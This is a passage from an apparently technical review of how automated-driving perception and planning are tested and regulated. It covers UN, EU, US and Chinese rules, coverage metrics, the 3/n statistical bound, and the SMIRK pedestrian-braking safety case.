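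Their formal definition treats a whole layout as a triggering condition if the robot violates a requirement at any moment, and as known to be safe otherwise. This is unreliable because the robot chooses its actions partly at random, so it may pass a layout in one run and fail in the next. Some generated layouts also contained more than the permitted ten obstacles, and a failure in one of these is weak evidence of whether the robot is safe in the conditions its developers designed it for.

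The experiment shows how to organise evidence under ISO 21448, but its obstacles never move, and it has no overall measure of how much of the scenario space was covered. Testing a car among moving pedestrians would need a much larger set of scenarios and a better test of what caused each failure.

### The new UN rules and their status

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two closely related texts on automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve each type of vehicle before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Countries that vote for a global technical regulation agree to put it through their own rulemaking process, but can decide not to adopt it.

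Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the underlying treaty that they have six months to object, until the end of January 2027. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the regulation was expected to enter into force in about a month, which does not fit this procedure.

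Both texts require the system to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver (Gardner, *UN automated driving regulation*, 2026). The law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), notes that the global regulation does not set a single performance figure for this. According to a UN session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the two drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

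A safety management system is the set of processes a company uses to find, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of its product. Auditors check whether the company has these processes and follows them. For scenario testing, that could mean checking who reviews a newly found failure, who decides whether it blocks a release, and which tests engineers repeat after retraining a network.

The safety case concerns the product itself. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes it as a set of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. For the car in the stopping example, part of it might look like this:

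- Claim: at up to 15 m/s, the car avoids pedestrians who become visible at 30 m or more.
- Argument: the planner tolerates detection lapses of up to 0.6 s at that distance, and longer lapses are sufficiently rare.
- Evidence: tests with injected lapses, the network's error statistics from real recordings, and track tests of the car's braking.

Each piece of evidence supports a different part of the argument. The recordings are needed to establish how rare long lapses are, and the track tests are needed to check whether the simulated brakes are too strong, which could make the 0.6 s figure wrong.

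### How regulators can check the manufacturer's tests

The UN rules require manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-road tests, and to show that their test environments are credible. ISO/PAS 34506 now offers a procedure for showing this for simulators. A June 2026 amendment to the UN rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document each simulation toolchain's scope and limitations. For instance, a company that injects errors into the object list would have to disclose that these tests bypass the camera and the network.

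The manufacturer chooses most of the scenarios. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its safety concept must describe how it selected them to cover the situations the system can reasonably be expected to meet. The manufacturer could still choose easy tests. For example, it could sample speeds and pedestrian positions independently, find few dangerous combinations, and present thousands of passed runs.

Confirmatory tests let the authority check such evidence. In an explanation that the European Commission proposed in April 2026, the assessor uses the safety case and the system description to choose these tests. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the tests may be virtual if the simulator is suitable, and may include conditions at the edge of the operational design domain or outside it. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises a proposal from the engineering association SAE that goes further. It would let the authority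 point out scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence, request tests of them, and vary the starting conditions of tests that the manufacturer had already run.

Such variations would help detect a system that passes only the exact cases its developers prepared it for. Both texts are still proposals, however. A guidance document to help authorities apply the UN rules may come up for adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The draft creates no new obligations. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a UK paper from September 2026 that found requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no matching provision for assessing them.

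After release, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report safety-relevant events, which can reveal hazardous scenarios that earlier tests missed. Crashes are too rare to be the only signal, so regulators are also interested in warning signs. Research that the European Commission presented in October 2026 used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from recordings of human drivers. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving somewhat better than time to collision, with scores of 0.88 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One plausible reason is that time to collision does not detect tailgating at a constant gap.

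The UN rules have not yet settled how to treat neural networks that drive end to end. Japan has proposed examining whether these networks need their own requirements, because their decisions are hard to explain and reproduce. A Dutch proposal would instead regulate how companies manage their data, training and updates, so that each updated model would not need a new approval. This would save a lot of work, but the companies' own processes would have to include enough new tests after each update, because earlier scenario results would no longer be valid. The working group has until January 2029 to submit its draft amendments.

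### The fixed limits in EU law

The EU regulation resembles the UN rules in its reliance on safety management and documentation, but it also contains a minimum set of scenarios with numbers. For a pedestrian who enters the car's lane, the time to collision above which the car must avoid hitting her is

TTC = v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2

where v is the car's speed, β its maximum deceleration (6 m/s² for a car with belted passengers), ρ the time it needs to start braking (0.1 s) and τ the time until the brakes reach full strength (0.3 s). At 15 m/s this gives 1.5 s, or 22.5 m. The limit applies only if the pedestrian was visible for at least 0.72 s before she entered the lane, and it applies in all environmental conditions.

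Perception therefore has some time to detect her, but the regulation does not set a maximum delay. In the limiting case at 15 m/s, she becomes visible at 33.3 m. The car in the stopping example needs 20.6 m, so it would still stop in time if perception failed to list her for about 0.8 s. A car with weaker brakes would need faster perception to meet the same requirement.

The rules for crossing pedestrians depend on whether something hides them. A car travelling at up to 60 km/h has to avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at no more than 5 km/h. If an obstacle hides her at first, the car only has to slow by at least 20 km/h before the impact. Suppose a car approaches at 54 km/h and fails to detect such a pedestrian for a full second after she becomes visible at 30 m. It hits her at 32 km/h but meets this requirement, because it has slowed by 22 km/h. The car might still violate other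 provisions, since the regulation also calls for anticipatory driving near hidden pedestrians and for a system free of unreasonable risk.

In one test for needless braking, the car must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for an object it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. A manufacturer therefore cannot pass simply by making perception treat everything as an obstacle.

Beyond the minimum set, the manufacturer has to generate scenarios that cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations, and document how it did so. It can start from recorded data or expert knowledge. The parameters should not be limited to values in existing databases, which allows the use of the search methods described in earlier sections. The regulation mentions thresholds for test coverage but gives no values.

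Authorities also test the real vehicle. They imitate faults by feeding false output signals into individual units, and they check scenarios with objects that are difficult to detect. Simulation can add evidence, especially for situations that are hard to stage on a track, but it cannot replace these physical tests for approval.

The rules for automated parking come closest to specifying what perception must detect. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares the way for unlimited numbers of self-parking cars, whereas driverless vehicles approved under the existing scheme are limited to 1,500 registrations per type each year. A self-parking car may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path. The manufacturer declares the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and testers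 place an object of that size behind curves and on ramps. This gives the authority a perception limit it can test, but the manufacturer chooses that limit. If the system misses a crawling toddler, the manufacturer could declare a larger minimum size. The authority could object, since it sets the pass criteria and can demand additional scenarios.

### Voluntary guidance in the United States

In the United States, no federal authority approves an automated driving system before it goes on the road. NHTSA's guidance is voluntary, so companies do not have to run scenario tests even if the guidance recommends them. On 31 July 2026 the agency asked for comments on an update, with a deadline a year later. The update may include chapters on safety management systems, safety cases, and verification with advanced test methods. The US representative at the UN talks praised the global regulation and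 said the government would publish the draft for public comment, but neither makes the regulation US law.

Federal regulators act mainly after a problem occurs. The Zoox and Waymo recalls described earlier followed problems with smoke and construction zones on real roads. Scenario tests could have found such problems sooner, but federal law does not require companies to show regulators beforehand that they have looked for them.

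China's binding national standard, GB 44721:2026, takes effect for new vehicle types on 1 July 2027 and for all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative at the UN talks said the country's rules are based on the draft global regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions.

### No required search method or detection rate

The documents differ in how much scenario evidence they demand and in whether anyone has to comply.

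| Document | Legal force | Scenario evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Voluntary standard | Tests of the reaction to faults |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard | Tests of known scenarios and a search for unknown ones |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Edge cases that test the AI component |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard | Whatever the claims in the safety case need |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Binding where countries apply it, once in force | Virtual, track and road tests, with a justified choice of scenarios |
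| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Depends on national adoption | Much the same as No. 185 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding | A minimum set plus scenarios that the manufacturer generates |
| US federal guidance | Voluntary | None required |

None of these standards and regulations requires manufacturers to use a particular search method, such as a covering array or a genetic algorithm, or sets a maximum error rate for perception.

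Regulators have good reasons not to set an error rate for perception. A legal requirement to detect objects in, say, at least 99% of frames would not account for how long each detection failure lasts or how much time the car has to brake. Rules about avoiding collisions, such as the EU's limits, test perception and control together.

Letting developers choose their search method is harder to defend without safeguards. A required method would soon be out of date, and developers might tune their systems to it. But the choice can matter a great deal. SafePlanner, for example, found more than twice as many distinct faults as random testing in the same time. A company that used only random testing could truthfully report that it had searched for hazardous scenarios, and an authority that saw only its results could not tell how many faults a better search would have found. The authority would learn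 more if the documentation also listed the parameter ranges, the number of simulations and the results of a second search method on the same software.

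## How much test results can support a claim that a vehicle is safe

A single crash refutes the claim that a car always stops for a pedestrian who becomes visible 30 m ahead. Passed tests can't prove it, but they support it more when the tester has searched thoroughly for failures. For example, the commercial truck planner described earlier did not crash in 2,000 random simulations, but a search that learned which position errors were dangerous made it crash in nine of 300 simulations.

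Testers can describe how thorough their tests were by counting the kinds of situation they included, or by calculating how likely an unsafe car would be to pass as many tests.

### What coverage percentages measure

Coverage is the percentage of items on a list that the tests have exercised, so a coverage figure means little unless the reader knows what is on the list. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) distinguishes coverage of scenarios, situations and requirements, and uses coverage as a criterion for deciding when to stop testing.

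To measure how well recorded scenarios cover an operational design domain, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, sort them into categories, such as "cut-in", and add tags, such as "truck nearby". Their measure is

coverage = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

where N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, n is the number required, and the sum runs over all pairs of tag and category. Suppose that two tags and two categories give four pairs with 50, 10, 4 and 0 scenarios, and that n is 10. Coverage is then (10 + 10 + 4 + 0) / 40 = 60%. The 40 surplus scenarios in the first pair don't make up for the empty one.

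On recordings from German motorways, with 18 tags and ten categories, coverage was 100% for n = 10 and fell for larger n. A second measure, the share of recorded time that belongs to at least one category, was about 75%. It rose to 100% on the same recordings when de Gelder and colleagues added the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle".

Testers also have to choose, somewhat arbitrarily, how to divide continuous parameters into bins. For example, the car travelling at 15 m/s needs 35.6 m to stop when its perception misses a pedestrian for one second. If one bin contains all sight distances from 30 to 45 m, a single passed test at 40 m counts as covering it, even though the car crashes at every distance below 35.6 m. Narrower bins would reveal this, but the number of bin combinations multiplies with every added parameter.

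In *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Tahir and Alexander (2021) tested a camera-based car in the CARLA simulator with 12 kinds of encounter at a T-junction and eight environmental factors, each divided into six bins. Their generator favours the bins it has used least. It counts each factor separately, so 12 well-chosen runs could cover every encounter and every bin, but only 12 of the roughly 20 million combinations. Separate counting also ignores correlations between factors such as rainfall and road wetness, so the generator can use runs on heavy rain over a dry road while common combinations remain untested.

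They then planted three faults in the car's object detection, one at a time, and counted the extra failures in 100 runs. The coverage-based generator triggered the faults 28, 21 and 7 times, and random generation triggered them 39, 24 and 10 times, so better coverage did not expose the faults more often. But it gave each kind of encounter a similar number of tests, which makes their failure rates easier to compare, although the rates are still rough with about eight runs per encounter.

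### Clean runs and the 3/n bound

The statistical approach starts from the share p of real driving situations in which the car fails. If a tester draws n situations independently and at random from real driving conditions, the car passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

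After 3,000 runs without a failure, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the car fails in no more than about one situation in 1,000. A bound of one in a million requires three million such runs. A single failure in n runs raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the developers repair the fault, the software is a new version and the count restarts from zero.

ISO 21448 contains the same rule for road tests. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that the required distance without hazardous behaviour is −ln(α) divided by the acceptable rate of such behaviour per kilometre, where α is the accepted risk of passing a system that is no better than the limit. With α = 0.05 and one hazardous event allowed per million kilometres, the car has to drive three million kilometres without one. For the EU's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths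 per hour, it would have to drive 30 million hours without a death, or 900 million km at 30 km/h.

The 3/n rule does not hold for scenarios chosen by a search. Suppose that 1% of real situations involve a pedestrian at dusk and that the car fails in all of them. A search that varies only speeds and distances in daylight can produce 3,000 runs without a failure. The rule would give a failure rate of at most one in 1,000, when the true rate is one in 100. Runs in a search also depend on one another. Simulated annealing may try 3,000 small variations of one street scene, which provide little evidence about any other street.

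A high failure rate in a search does not imply a high failure rate on the road. If a genetic algorithm makes the car crash in 600 of 3,000 runs, it has found a dangerous region of scenarios, but the 20% does not measure how often drivers enter that region. Importance sampling uses weights to correct for how the scenarios were chosen, but covering arrays and genetic algorithms normally provide no such weights.

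### A proposed statistical foundation

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that current practice leaves four questions open:

- when testers may stop
- how much risk remains when they do
- whether chosen scenarios improve safety more than random driving does
- how the simulator's inaccuracy affects the answer

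Full coverage answers none of them, because it shows which parts of the scenario space the tests have entered but not how often the car would fail there. The remaining danger is the residual risk. Zhao and colleagues propose to express it as the probability of failure per scenario, θ, for a scenario drawn at random from real driving. If the tester divides driving into families of scenarios,

θ = Σ θᵢ wᵢ

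where θᵢ is the failure probability within family i and wᵢ is the family's share of real driving. The risk formula in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) also multiplies each term by the harm that a failure would cause.

The weights can change which tests are worth running next. Suppose hidden pedestrians appear in 1% of driving situations, and the car fails 50 of 1,000 random runs with them but passes all 1,000 runs without them. Failures with hidden pedestrians contribute 0.01 × 5% = 0.05% to θ. The 1,000 passes are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3% in the other 99% of situations, so most of the uncertainty about θ comes from the situations where testing found no failures.

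Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a car much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of normal operation. They use a single fault to model the choice between chosen and random tests. In the following example, the fault affects 10% of the scenarios in one of 100 families, and the tester has 1,000 runs.

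| The family's share of real driving | Chance of missing the fault with ten runs per family | Chance of missing it with 1,000 random runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 35% | 90% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.004% |

Spreading the runs evenly is better for the rare family and far worse for the common one, where the fault would cause a failure in one of every 100 scenarios. In the model, a repair removes the fault and adds no new one, but retraining a neural network does not guarantee this.

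A proposed test for the simulator, called risk estimation fidelity, requires the failure rates estimated from simulated and real scenarios to differ by no more than a tolerance ε, at a stated confidence level. In one example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). With a tolerance of two percentage points, the simulator reaches only 83% confidence and fails the test, which requires 95%. After improvements, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) and passes.

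The qualified simulator then runs 50,000 scenarios. After Zhao and colleagues add the tolerance on both sides, the 90% interval for the real failure rate is 0.7% to 5.0%. But the 500 road scenarios alone give about 2.1% to 4.7% at the same confidence, so the simulations have not narrowed the estimate. The simulations are useful only if the tolerance is small compared with the failure rate, and for rare crashes, reaching a tolerance that small would take an enormous number of road tests. Zhao and colleagues present their models as a proof of concept and acknowledge that failure rates can be equal even when the failures differ.

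Companies have no standard rule for when to stop testing either. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine testing experts at nine companies. The experts decide using a mixture of requirements, coverage figures, mileage targets and engineering experience, and two said time and resources also limit how much they test. None reported an established way to determine when scenario coverage is sufficient.

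### SMIRK, a safety case open to inspection

Manufacturers rarely publish their safety cases. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete one for the neural-network part of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in the Pro-SiVIC simulator. SMIRK's operational design domain is deliberately easy, with a rural road in clear daylight, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

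When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a YOLOv5 network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects objects that do not resemble the training images. If the first network detects a pedestrian and the second does not reject it, SMIRK brakes at full strength. The top requirement is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, and the team derived numerical limits for perception from this requirement.

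They generated images of eight simulated people and reserved three (a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker) for the final check. Engineers who had not developed the network ran this check on 208,884 images.

| Requirement | Limit applied | Pedestrian network alone | With the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
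| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The anomaly detector was needed to meet the limit on false detections, but it also rejected real people. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all the requirements. But the written requirement for the last row allows two or more misses in only 1% of sequences, not 3%, and the complete system failed that limit.

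Results also differed greatly between the three people, which the averages don't show. Of the 2,762 additional misses caused by the anomaly detector, 2,546 were of the construction worker. All the additional misses occurred within 50 m, so at that range SMIRK missed him in roughly 9% of images, above the 7% limit that it met on average. The paper examines children as the most difficult group and doesn't discuss this result. These misses matter all the more because SMIRK never reconsiders an object it has rejected.

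To test the complete system, the team reduced 2,430 combinations of pedestrian, position, speed and angle to 25 scenarios that cover every pair of values. Another 13 scenarios used spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids, for which SMIRK should not brake. SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and in none of the 13 with shapes. It also passed when the team randomly varied the scenarios' numerical values by up to 10%.

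To pass, SMIRK had only to brake, not avoid a collision, and the car hit two of the 25 pedestrians. One started 20 m away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 m/s and had slowed only to 15.99 m/s on impact. The collision came after about a second, so it was probably unavoidable, but prompt braking should have reduced the speed by about 5 m/s. The recorded delay was zero because the clock started only when the radar signalled an imminent collision. The test therefore can't show whether the radar or the brakes reacted late.

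### How AMLAS connects the evidence

SMIRK's safety case follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. AMLAS has six stages and calls for 34 documents. Each stage ends with an argument that supports the claims of the other stages.

| Stage | Claim | Main evidence for SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The network meets its safety requirements within the operational design domain | System description and hazard analysis |
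| 2. Requirements | The network's requirements correctly express what the system needs | Formal inspection by the project partners |
| 3. Data | The images are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Code reviews and statistics of the images |
| 4. Learning | The developers chose and trained the network appropriately | Development log and 139,526 test images |
| 5. Verification | The network meets its requirements on images not used in development | The independent check |
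| 6. Deployment | It still meets them inside the complete system | The simulated scenarios and a log of known errors |

This structure lets a reader trace each claim to a result and so find the gap between the 1% and 3% limits, but it doesn't make the limits right. The team took the 93% figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that it worked for SMIRK, but did not derive it from an acceptable crash rate. The safety case therefore contains no figure for residual risk.

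A reader cannot calculate a failure rate from the tests. Even if the 25 pedestrian scenarios had been random draws from real driving, 25 successful responses would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 12%. The 208,884 images provide less evidence than that many independent samples would, because they come from fewer than 2,000 short simulated scenes and neighbouring images are nearly identical. Borg and colleagues also acknowledge that all pedestrians have the same radar signature, that simple shapes stand in for everything that is not a pedestrian, and that nobody has checked how far the results apply to a physical car.

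Other researchers do put a number on the top claim. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) multiplies the rate of harmful perception errors (23%) by the frequency of the situation in which they matter (once every 500 m), assuming that every such error causes a crash. At the paper's speed of 40 km/h, this gives a crash about every three minutes. The assumption is cautious, but so pessimistic that the result can't be used to tell a good system from a bad one. The method leaves the final judgement to a human safety expert.

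### What survives retraining

If SMIRK's developers retrained the pedestrian network to recognise construction workers, some of the evidence would still hold.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis, operational design domain and requirements | Still valid |
| Scenario definitions | Still usable, but the new network may need additional ones |
| Confidence threshold for detections | Choose it again |
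| Results on the verification images | Repeat |
| Results of the anomaly detector | Repeat, because it examines the part of the image that the pedestrian network selects |
| Results of the simulated driving scenarios | Repeat |

The verification images can show how the new network performs on unfamiliar people only if the developers have not used those images for training. Once they add the construction worker to the training data, images of him can no longer serve this purpose. The simulator had only eight suitable people, and the team had used them all, so the next version would need new ones.

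A safety case can make such changes easier to trace. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) attaches tags to the argument and expresses each piece of evidence as a number or a formula, so engineers can run a query to find the evidence that a change has made invalid. In the perception safety case of *The missing link* (2021), the claims depend on the perception task rather than on a particular network. After retraining, engineers remeasure the error rates on the same test datasets, and a program recalculates the higher-level limits.

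Mathematical proofs about a network can sometimes still hold after the network changes. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) reuses a proof about a simplified version of the old network if that version also describes the new one.

Clean test runs are harder to carry over to new conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives old runs partial credit. In its example, a car has driven 1,000 winter scenarios without failure and now drives in summer, and an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Under the paper's cautious assumptions, the 1,000 winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. If the car has also completed 200 summer scenarios without failure, adding the winter results raises confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 from 84% to 90%. Further winter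 driving would add little.

That calculation assumes the software stays fixed, and the paper leaves software changes to future work. For a retrained network, the 90% would be difficult to justify, because retraining can introduce new errors. Without that justification, the count of clean runs restarts at zero. Testers can still run the new version on the same 3,000 randomly drawn scenarios and apply the 3/n bound again, unless the developers have used those scenarios to improve it. In that case, the testers need a fresh random draw.
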